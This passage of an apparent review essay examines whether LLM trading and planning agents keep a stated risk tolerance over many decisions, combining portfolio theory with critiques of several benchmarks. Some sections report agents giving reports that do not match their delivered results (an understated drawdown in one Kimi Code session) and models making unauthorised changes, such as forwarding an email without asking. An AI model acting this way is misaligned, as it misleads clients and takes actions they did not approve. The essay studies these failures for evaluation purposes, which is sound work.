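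Engineers have the same problem with spacecraft. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports that operators of two Mars rovers decided whether to correct the course before entry by checking the probability of a safe landing against a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. A limit on the chance that anything goes wrong over a whole plan is called a joint chance constraint, and it is hard to optimise directly. Ono and colleagues instead require the risks of the steps to add up to no more than the limit, which is slightly stricter. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances, so a plan that follows this rule stays within the limit whether or not the steps are independent. For the client, the rule allows a risk of 0.83%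 a month, barely less than 0.87%.

The agent can divide the limit unequally. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) treats the division of risk among steps as part of the planning problem. If the client's agent has a good reason to take a 4% risk in one month, it can still keep to 10% for the year by holding the other eleven months to about 0.59% each.

### When the steps depend on each other

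Investment decisions are rarely independent, because one recession can hurt all of them. The same twelve 2% risks can produce quite different totals.

| How the monthly losses are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One event causes all twelve | 2% | 2% |
| Independent | 21.5% | 2.3% |
| No two can happen in the same year | 24% | 0% |

If one event causes all the losses, the plan is well within the client's 10% limit on the chance of a severe loss. But if that event happens, she loses a fifth of her remaining money twelve times and ends up with 7% of her savings. A risk tolerance therefore needs to limit the size of a severe loss as well as its chance.

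Dependence can also turn small losses into a severe one. Losing 2% a month for a year costs 21.5% of the savings. Twelve such losses in a row are very unlikely if the months are independent, but much more likely if the agent holds the same failing investment throughout. The agent can also create dependence through its own behaviour, such as doubling its stakes after a loss to win the money back. In that case, the 2% estimate applies only until the first loss.

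Adding up the risks of the steps can also overstate the total. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems* (2020) describes this problem in planning a vehicle's path. If a vehicle hits an obstacle and stays there, the sum counts a new collision at every time step, so the estimate grows as the steps get shorter. If the steps are too long, the estimate misses collisions that happen between them. Similarly, if an account falls below the client's limit in March and is still below it in April, adding up the monthly risks counts the same breach twice.

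### Why a constant tolerance requires trading

The standard formula for the share to hold in stocks comes from Merton's *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty* (1969). It divides the expected excess return by the product of the CRRA coefficient and the variance. If stocks are expected to beat cash by 5 percentage points a year with a standard deviation of 20%, a client with a coefficient of 2.5 should hold 0.05 / (2.5 × 0.04), or 50%, in stocks. Past gains and losses don't change any of these inputs, so the target stays at 50%.

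Her agent has to trade to keep the share at 50% as prices change. Suppose she has $100, half of it in stocks, and stocks fall by 10%. She now has $45 in stocks and $95 in total, a share of 47.4%, so her agent has to buy $2.50 of stocks to get back to 50%. A client with a coefficient of 5 should hold only 25% in stocks, so her agent should buy less after the fall, about $1.88, but should still buy. If the first client's agent instead sells in the crash until she has 25% in stocks, it is acting as if she were twice as risk averse as she is, even if the sale looks prudent.

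This conclusion depends on Merton's assumptions. He assumes that the client's relative risk aversion doesn't change with her wealth, that she can trade continuously, and that she lives entirely off her investments. He also assumes that price changes are independent, with a constant average and variance, so a crash doesn't help predict later price changes. If volatility rises to 30% in the crash and the expected return doesn't change, the formula gives 22%, so selling is correct. If the expected excess return also rises, to 11.25%, the formula gives 50% again.

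Wages also change the result. Econ-ARK's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* notes that completely safe future wages are equivalent to extra wealth today, as long as the client can borrow against them. If she has $300,000 in savings and safe wages worth another $300,000, putting 50% of the total in stocks means $300,000, so all her savings belong there. If she retires with $600,000 and no more wages to come, only half her savings do, even though her risk aversion is the same.

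Some clients want a different kind of protection. Perold and Sharpe (1988), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, compare a constant mix with portfolio insurance, which sells stocks as they fall. In its simplest form, the investor chooses a floor and a multiplier m:

dollars in stocks = m × (assets − floor)

With $100, a floor of $75 and a multiplier of 2, the investor starts with $50 in stocks, like the client with the 50% target. After the 10% fall, the rule allows 2 × ($95 − $75) = $40 in stocks, so the agent must sell $5. The table shows the result of each approach if the market then returns to its starting level of 100 or drops from 90 to 80, ignoring interest and trading costs.

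| Approach | Stocks after the agent trades | Total if the market recovers | Total if it falls to 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold 50% in stocks | $47.50 | $100.28 | $89.72 |
| Do nothing | $45.00 | $100.00 | $90.00 |
| Protect a floor of $75 | $40.00 | $99.44 | $90.56 |

None of these is a mistake in itself. According to Perold and Sharpe, the best strategy is the one that fits the investor's risk tolerance, and the floor rule suits someone whose tolerance drops to zero at the floor. But the agent has to keep the floor fixed. If it keeps resetting the floor to 80% of current assets, the formula becomes 2 × 20%, a constant 40% in stocks with no floor. The agent can then lose nearly everything over time, even if it aims to risk only a fifth of what is left each month.

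### Whether many bets are better than one

An agent that expects to make many favourable bets might take more risk on each one than a client would take on a single bet. The economist Paul Samuelson examined this reasoning in *Risk and Uncertainty* in 1963. He had offered colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such tosses. Stefánsson notes in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that the 100 tosses win $5,000 on average, with only about a 0.04% chance of losing money overall.

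Samuelson argued that the colleague was wrong if he maximised expected utility. Suppose he would reject a single toss at any level of wealth he could reach during the series. After 99 tosses, he would reject the last one. That makes the 99th toss effectively the last, so he would reject it too, and so on back to the first. The chance of losing money shrinks as the series gets longer, but the largest possible loss grows to $10,000, and expected utility depends on both.

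The main reply is that few people would reject the toss at every level of wealth. In *Adding Risks*, Ross (1999) shows that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility, and calls it "quite usual". Samuelson had allowed for this in a footnote, since someone who rejects one toss today might accept it after winning a few.

The reply doesn't justify the colleague's choice if his risk aversion has the CRRA form. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, calculates how much wealth someone needs before accepting different numbers of tosses, excluding any series that could bankrupt them. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a person needs at least $401 to accept one toss and $1,103 to accept eleven. Someone whose wealth is between those amounts should therefore accept one toss but reject eleven, the opposite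 of what the colleague wanted.

These thresholds are also very low. A client with $50,000 would need a coefficient of about 240 to reject a single toss, and the formula for stocks would then give her a stock share of 0.5%. Many people who would decline the toss hold far more in stocks than that. An agent that inferred a client's coefficient from her refusals of small bets would keep nearly all of her savings in cash, so a series of overcautious steps can also add up to a plan she doesn't want.

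Theories that allow risk aversion about money itself can justify the colleague's choices. The chooser in the earlier example of Buchak's theory, who squares probabilities, rejects a single toss. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) calculates that the same chooser values 100 tosses at about $4,005 and would accept any bundle of three or more. Under this theory, an agent can't judge a bet properly without knowing how many similar ones will follow.

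How much risk an agent should take also depends on whose bets it counts together. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue service that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Someone making this choice once may reasonably prefer the certain rescue. For a developer who sets the policy for 100 independent cases, the gamble has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer people than the certain option, so Thoma argues that the developer should want the agent to be risk neutral. The argument is weaker for personal savings, because one client's gain doesn't offset another's loss and a market crash hits all the clients at once.

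Samuelson's distinction between adding risks and subdividing them is useful for an individual client. A client who takes one hundred tosses at the original stakes puts $10,000 at risk. If each toss instead wins $2 or loses $1, the hundred tosses together have the same average gain as the single original toss, $50, but a standard deviation of $15 instead of $150. Splitting a fixed stake over more decisions makes a plan safer, but only if their outcomes are at least partly independent.

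Even a very favourable bet can ruin a client if the agent stakes too much on it. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a coin toss that returns three times the stake or nothing. A risk-neutral agent would bet everything each time, and after ten tosses would have one chance in 1,024 of having any money left. For a client with a CRRA coefficient of 1, the right stake is a quarter of her money on each toss.

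### Four ways to fail

Suppose a client wants 50% in stocks, but after six months her agent holds 30%. At least four failures could explain this, and each needs a different fix.

Drift is a gradual move away from the target without any new reason. It can happen when the agent does nothing, because market prices change the mix of assets. Rattray, Van Hemert and colleagues show that a US portfolio with 60% in stocks in 1927 would have had 76% by 1929 and 32% by 1932 if nobody had traded. Drift can also happen when the agent bases each decision on the previous one instead of the original instruction. Regular rebalancing to the stated target would correct both kinds of drift.

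Overreaction means changing how much risk is taken after a recent gain or loss by more than the target and the new market information justify. Examples include selling in a panic and raising the stakes to recover a loss.

An unsafe combination is a set of decisions that are each acceptable but together exceed the client's limit, like the twelve monthly risks of 2%. An agent might discover the problem late and sell most of its stocks to compensate. The agent needs to keep a running total of the risk it has taken.

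An agent that misreads a vague mandate will consistently follow a target the client didn't intend. "Preserve capital" could mean keeping a small constant share in stocks, keeping the account above a minimum value, or holding no stocks at all. After a crash, an agent keeping a constant share would buy stocks, while one protecting a minimum value would sell them. The agent should ask the client what she means, because more discipline wouldn't correct a misreading.

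### What a test has to record

A test first needs a stated target with a number and a time period, such as 50% in stocks with monthly rebalancing, or at most a 10% chance of losing a fifth of the savings by December. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the model departed from the target or interpreted it differently.

They also need a record of every decision, including decisions not to trade, with the holdings before and after, the prices, and everything in the prompt at the time. The agent's forecasts matter too, because cutting stocks from 50% to 22% is correct if expected volatility has risen to 30% and nothing else has changed. An agent could make up a forecast to justify a sale, so it is safer for the test to supply the expected returns and volatility.

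Finally, the test needs controls that face the same market. A program that always returns to 50% shows how far the tested agent has strayed at each date, and a portfolio that never trades shows how much of the gap comes from inaction. The most informative control is a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, holdings and market data but no record of earlier decisions and results. If the fresh copy returns to 50% and the long-running agent doesn't, something in the history caused the difference. Researchers can then repeat the run in a flat market to distinguish active drift from overreaction, since only the drift should still appear.

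If the fresh copy makes the same error, the instruction is a more likely cause. In that case, replacing "preserve capital" with "hold 50% in stocks" should remove the error. To detect unsafe combinations, researchers have to calculate the combined risk of all the recorded positions, including how their losses depend on each other, and compare it with the client's limit.

Counting severe losses is a poor substitute for this calculation unless the test covers many simulated years. In ten simulated years, an agent with a 21.5% annual risk has about a 9% chance of no severe loss, while an agent at the 10% limit has a 65% chance of at least one. Over 100 simulated years, the expected counts are about 22 and 10, a difference that is usually large enough to tell the two agents apart.

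## Evidence from simulated trading, gambling and planning

An instruction about risk may affect an agent's first decision but not its hundredth. Testing this requires a simulation in which the agent is told how much risk to take and then makes many decisions. Some simulations don't include that instruction. For example, Sun and colleagues asked for market trends, a risk estimate and an allocation in their portfolio prompt, but they didn't describe a client.

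*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full test. It concludes that mandates such as "preserve capital" lose influence as market information accumulates, which it calls mandate salience decay. Its results show that agents hold very different portfolios from the ones the benchmark expects, but the evidence that mandates lose influence is much weaker.

### Three mandates in three markets

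Safder and colleagues tested 18 models, from small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model played three investors, with a prompt describing each investor's personality and trading style. The benchmark has a target cash share for each investor.

| Investor | Risk appetite in the prompt | Target cash share | Main point of the daily reminder |
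| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | Very low | 100% | Protect the principal and avoid volatility |
| Balanced | Medium | 50% | Trust the model and ignore the news |
| Aggressive | Medium to high | 20% | Buy if the trend is up, sell if it breaks |

The agent started with $10,000 and decided on each of 200 days whether to buy, sell or hold one invented asset. The software generated the asset's price from a hidden fundamental value. In the flat market, the value had no trend and the price stayed close to it. In the crash, the value declined and the price then dropped to about 92% of it. In the bubble, the price rose far above the value. Every agent traded in five random versions of each market, once with only the original prompt and once with a reminder after each day's market data.

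| Market | Measure | Without reminders | With daily reminders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | Average distance from the target cash share | 0.391 | 0.342 |
| Crash | Largest fall in the portfolio's value | 26.2% | 22.9% |
| Bubble | Decisions that fit the hidden value | 85.9% | 78.4% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Reminders brought agents closer to their targets in the flat market and reduced losses in the crash, but worsened decisions in the bubble. Even with reminders, the average agent was 34 percentage points from its target cash share.

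The flat-market average combines opposite effects on different investors. Reminders helped the cautious investor in 17 of the 18 models and the balanced one in 11, but the aggressive one in only two. Models also differed in the crash, where reminders made Qwen2.5-7B's largest loss about 59% bigger. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved with reminders in all three markets.

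The crash and bubble measures don't show whether an agent followed its mandate. Safder and colleagues use the largest fall in value as a sign of panic selling, but an agent that panics and sells everything on the first bad day loses very little. An aggressive investor with 80% in the asset should expect a large loss. In the bubble test, an agent that holds only cash while the price is below the hidden value counts as irrational, even though that is the cautious investor's target. Distance from target cash in the flat market is the best of the three measures of adherence.

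### Whether the mandates fade

The main evidence for fading comes from the crash, where the gap in losses between agents with and without reminders was 4.4 times as large in the last 50 days as in the first 50. Safder and colleagues argue that a fixed difference in risk tolerance would have produced a constant gap.

That isn't true of cumulative losses. Suppose one agent puts 60% of its money into the asset on the first day, another puts in 50%, and neither trades again. If the asset is down 8% by day 50, they have lost 4.8% and 4.0% of their money. If it is down 35% by day 200, they have lost 21.0% and 17.5%. The gap has grown from 0.8 to 3.5 percentage points, or about 4.4 times, without any change in either agent's behaviour.

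The agents' prompts also don't seem to get longer as the simulation goes on. Safder and colleagues describe the agent without reminders as a "stateless predictor" and give its decision rule as

P(action on day t | persona, market data for day t)

The market data include the current price, moving averages, trading volume and a news score, but no record of earlier conversations or decisions. If the software works as described, each decision starts with a new context, so no growing history can weaken the persona's influence between day 1 and day 200. Earlier trades can then affect a decision only through the agent's current holdings, which it seems to know, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited their exact value in one explanation.

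The flat market provides better evidence of change over time. Agents without reminders stayed about equally far from their targets for the first 100 days and then moved further away. But an agent can drift like this without forgetting anything. If it spends 1% of its remaining cash every day, it will have 61% of its cash left after 50 days, 37% after 100 and 13% after 200. In that case, the client still gets the wrong portfolio, but because the agent keeps buying without comparing the total with a target.

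In at least one case, a model departed from its target almost immediately. As the cautious investor without reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average distance of 0.903 from its target of 100% cash, so it held less than 10% in cash on average. It could have kept to the target for at most 19 of the 200 days. In an 800-day run, the average distance was 0.988, so it could have kept to the target for fewer than ten days.

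### What the agents knew about their targets

The cautious investor's prompt helps explain why. It doesn't specify what share to keep in cash, and it describes someone who prefers "Index Funds, Bonds, and sector leaders that have survived recessions." Buying a seemingly stable asset for this person fits a reasonable reading of the prompt, but the benchmark counts every purchase as a violation.

The reminders also add instructions that are not in the original prompt, such as "Protect the principal" in the cautious reminder. The experiment therefore varies the content of the instructions as well as how often agents receive them.

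A control experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the flat market replaced the reminder with a legal disclaimer of the same length. The disclaimer changed the average distance from the target by less than 0.05 for each investor. The real reminder reduced the average distance from 0.903 to 0.730 for the cautious investor but increased it from 0.188 to 0.300 for the aggressive one. This shows that the reminder's content matters, but not whether repeating it matters. Putting the same text in the original prompt once would test the effect of repetition. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the cautious investor's distance fell only from 0.962 to 0.901 in another experiment with the same model.

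The aggressive investor's reminder, to buy when the trend is up and sell when it breaks, conflicts with its target of a steady 80% in the asset. In a flat market, following the reminder can mean trading on small, meaningless price changes. With daily reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations sounded much more like the aggressive investor, according to a classifier trained on such text. But the model's distance from the target rose from 0.202 to 0.329, probably because it followed the reminder.

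Safder and colleagues also replaced the personality descriptions with two sentences that included the target cash share. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then held the cautious target exactly for the whole simulation, with or without reminders. For the aggressive investor, reminders no longer moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 further from the target. The cautious target was 100% cash, which an agent can hold by not buying anything, so a 50% target would have been a harder test. Still, the result suggests that the cautious agents' main problem was that the personality descriptions were too vague about how much cash to hold.

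### A year of trading with a fixed personality

In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether personality traits affect when agents change their trading style. They ran 32 agents on each of GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The agents traded five large US stocks at their real 2024 prices. Half began as technical traders, who rely on price patterns, and half as fundamental traders, who rely on company accounts. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch to the other style.

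The prompts gave each agent a strong or weak version of four traits. A loss-averse agent should be slower to switch styles after poor results, and a herding agent should join the more popular style. The third trait should make agents switch when the other style has earned more, and the fourth should move them to the fundamental style when prices are far from estimated value. For each trait, Li and colleagues scored how well an agent's switching fitted the theory. The table shows how often an agent with the strong version scored higher than one with the weak version, where 50% means no effect.

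| Trait | GPT-4o mini | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss aversion | 84% | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| Herding | 55% | 54% | 55% | 68% |
| Response to the other style's profits | 68% | 59% | 51% | 51% |
| Response to mispricing | 61% | 48% | 47% | 51% |

Loss aversion had a statistically significant effect in all four models. Among the other twelve results, only the two at 68% were significant, both with p = 0.04. Two or more significant results would occur by chance about 12% of the time if none of these traits had an effect and the tests were independent. Simple rule-based traders scored between 72% and 93% on the four traits, so the scores can detect the traits in agents that have them.

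The loss-aversion score is the average fall in an agent's return from the previous period, counting a rise as zero, across the periods in which the agent kept its style. An agent with more money in stocks has larger swings in its returns, so it can score higher without being any slower to switch styles. The score therefore doesn't measure how heavily an agent weighs losses. The loss-averse prompt told agents to hold or even add to losing positions, which may have increased their stockholdings and, in turn, their scores.

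No agent had a stated risk tolerance, and a trader of either style could keep 20% or 80% of their money in stocks. The prompts also asked agents to trade actively and maximise profit, which may have overridden the weaker traits. The study provides little evidence about whether an initial instruction lasts, because the software repeated the traits at every review and Li and colleagues didn't compare the start of the year with the end.

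### Repeated gambles

Gambling games are a simpler way to study persistence because the software controls the odds. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) had GPT-4.1 play three slot machines as a rich, a middle-income and a poor person, with 50 sessions per persona on each machine. In each of up to 50 rounds per session, the model placed a bet or stopped, without knowing the odds. A win paid twice the bet. The first machine paid out half the time. The second paid out 35% of the time, for an average loss of 30 cents per dollar bet. The third started at 40%, and its chance of paying out rose by 5 percentage points after each loss, up to 80%.

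| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 |

The count includes the round in which the model stopped, so the rich persona usually left without placing a bet. Dubedy interprets this as GPT-4.1 behaving as prospect theory predicts without being told to, with the poor persona taking risks to escape a loss. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 followed each persona's goal, which is itself an instruction about risk. In Cho and colleagues' questionnaire, which gave no such goals, personas with below-average wealth had much lower risk tolerance than richer ones. Testing every goal with every balance would separate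 the effect of wealth from that of the instruction.

The poor persona stayed willing to gamble. At least half of its sessions reached the 50-round limit, and its own rating of the risk hardly changed from round to round. A client wouldn't necessarily want this, because whether a risk is "calculated" depends on the odds, which the model could have estimated from its results. An agent should keep its client's risk tolerance over a long run, but it should also revise its forecasts. At the poor persona's average bet of $6.74, the machine that won 35% of the time has an expected loss of about $2 a round, enough to use up $50 in about 25 rounds. Yet GPT-4.1 rated that machine's fairness at 54 out of 100 on average, only slightly below the 60 it gave to the machine that won half the time.

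*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* examines what models do after losses. Six models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, started with $100 and played a slot machine with a 30% chance of tripling the bet. The models lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. When the software fixed each bet at $10, they went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could bet between $5 and $100, bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

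Larger bets explain only part of the difference. In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B more freedom one step at a time.

| Betting rule | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
| --- | --- |
| The software sets a $70 bet every round | 2% |
| The model chooses a bet of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model chooses a bet of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| The model chooses a bet of up to $100 every round | 80% |

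With a fixed $70 bet, the model usually stopped after its first loss. When it could choose its bet each round, it played about 16 rounds. Being able to change the bet seems to have kept it playing longer.

The evidence that models deliberately chase losses is less clear. When the six models could choose how much to bet, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a single loss. Part of this rise occurs because a loss shrinks the balance. A model that bets $30 of $100, loses, and bets $30 again has raised its share from 30% to 43% without raising its bet.

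In a second game, asking models to set their own profit target had the separate effect of raising bankruptcies from about 19% to 36%, and the models often raised the target while playing. Telling them to maximise the final balance had no such effect.

None of these prompts stated a client's risk tolerance, so the bankruptcies aren't failures to follow one. Researchers could still use them to design a test of overreaction, for example by telling the agent to stop once it has lost $20 and comparing how well it obeys when bets are fixed and when it chooses them freely.

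*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 agents $10,000 each to bet on events or put into other options. Descriptions in the prompt gave each agent a high, medium or low risk tolerance. In early trials, the low-tolerance agents rarely bet and put most or all of their money elsewhere, so the main experiment left them out. Betting so little fits a low risk tolerance, but it may have been too cautious for a client who wanted a few small bets, which can't be judged without a numerical target.

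### Building a strategy with a risk rule

*FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. Each ran in its own developer's coding agent (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Kimi Code). A simulated client wanted an investment strategy that covered stock selection, trade timing, the weight of each stock, risk control, order placement and trading costs. The client started with a vague request and revealed details only when the agent raised them. The agent had to find data online, test the strategy on past prices and deliver the results.

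Each agent tried ten tasks three times. The agents delivered the client's strategy in only 25 of the 120 sessions, and no session passed all of the benchmark's checks. The delivered trades did not reproduce the returns in the agent's report in any session.

Much of this failure has nothing to do with risk. Risk control was one part of the strategy, with options such as a stop-loss, a limit on the fall from a peak, or a volatility target. Checks on the parts with real choices failed in 38% to 52% of sessions, with the highest rate for stock selection. The rate for risk control should therefore fall in that range, so these figures are no evidence that agents neglect risk rules more than other instructions. The total also includes a separate check that every rule has one precise definition, which failed in 68% of sessions.

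A failed check on risk control may reflect unfinished work rather than an ignored rule, because 70% of the agents' turns ran into a five-minute limit. To pass, an agent had to show positions changing because of the rule; promising in the report to follow it wasn't enough. Agents didn't fail for missing details that the client never mentioned, so some failures must involve rules that the client had stated.

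In one Kimi Code session, the simulated client wanted a stop at a 20% fall from the peak. The report gave the largest fall as 18.96%, but the portfolio values the agent delivered show a fall of 21.91%. The strategy may still have had a stop, since prices can fall past the limit before it can sell. But the breach didn't appear in the report, and the client was satisfied. Simulated clients were satisfied in 35 sessions, all of which failed at least one automatic check.

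*FinCosmos* tests whether an agent can turn a stated rule into a working program, not whether the agent itself would follow the rule for a year. The advantage of using a program is that it applies the same limit every day. *MemTrial* (2026) uses this approach for portfolio agents. The model proposes a portfolio, and software then enforces the client's maximum share of risky assets and minimum share of defensive ones. If the maximum for risky assets is 50% and the model proposes 70%, the software reduces the share before trading.

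Such limits work even if the model ignores the mandate, so a portfolio that stays within them isn't evidence that the model follows the mandate. They also don't determine how much risk the model takes below the maximum. For example, an agent that holds 10% in risky assets satisfies a 50% maximum. According to the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026), many trading systems include risk controls, but researchers rarely test the effect of those controls separately.

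### Planning outside finance

Risk tolerance also matters in planning. A traveller might accept a 10% chance of missing a connection to save money, and an engineer might accept a 1% chance of an outage to release an update today. A test could state the limit, supply the probabilities and check whether the whole plan stays within the limit. Small risks add up, as they do in investing. If a trip has three connections, each with an independent 4% chance of a miss, the chance of missing at least one is about 11.5%, which exceeds the traveller's limit.

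*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 201 multi-step tasks outside finance, involving emails, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change that the user hadn't authorised. When the request was ambiguous, the rate was 38.8%, although the prompt told models to ask if they were unsure. In one task, two emails matched the user's description, and some models forwarded one without asking which one the user meant.

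This is a general safety failure rather than a failure to follow a risk tolerance, because no user had stated one and the benchmark treats the same action as wrong for everyone. To test whether agents follow a user's risk tolerance, the benchmark would have to include the probability that each email is the right one and how much harm a mistake would do, then vary how much risk the user accepts. An agent might reasonably guess for a bold user in cases where it should ask a cautious one.

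*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) studied persistence with a version of the marshmallow test, a test of children's self-control. Eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-3.1, could take one point at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for two. They took the single point in about one in six of the 84,540 runs. Both rewards are certain, so the task measures patience rather than willingness to take risks.

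Bogdanov and colleagues' method would still be useful for testing financial mandates because it records the step at which each agent gives in, which separates immediate failures from later ones. More than a third of the early claims came at the first step, before any history could have weakened the agent's commitment. A trading benchmark could record the first day on which an agent's cash share leaves a set range around its target. An agent that leaves the range on day 2 probably misunderstood the mandate, while one that leaves it on day 150 may have drifted.
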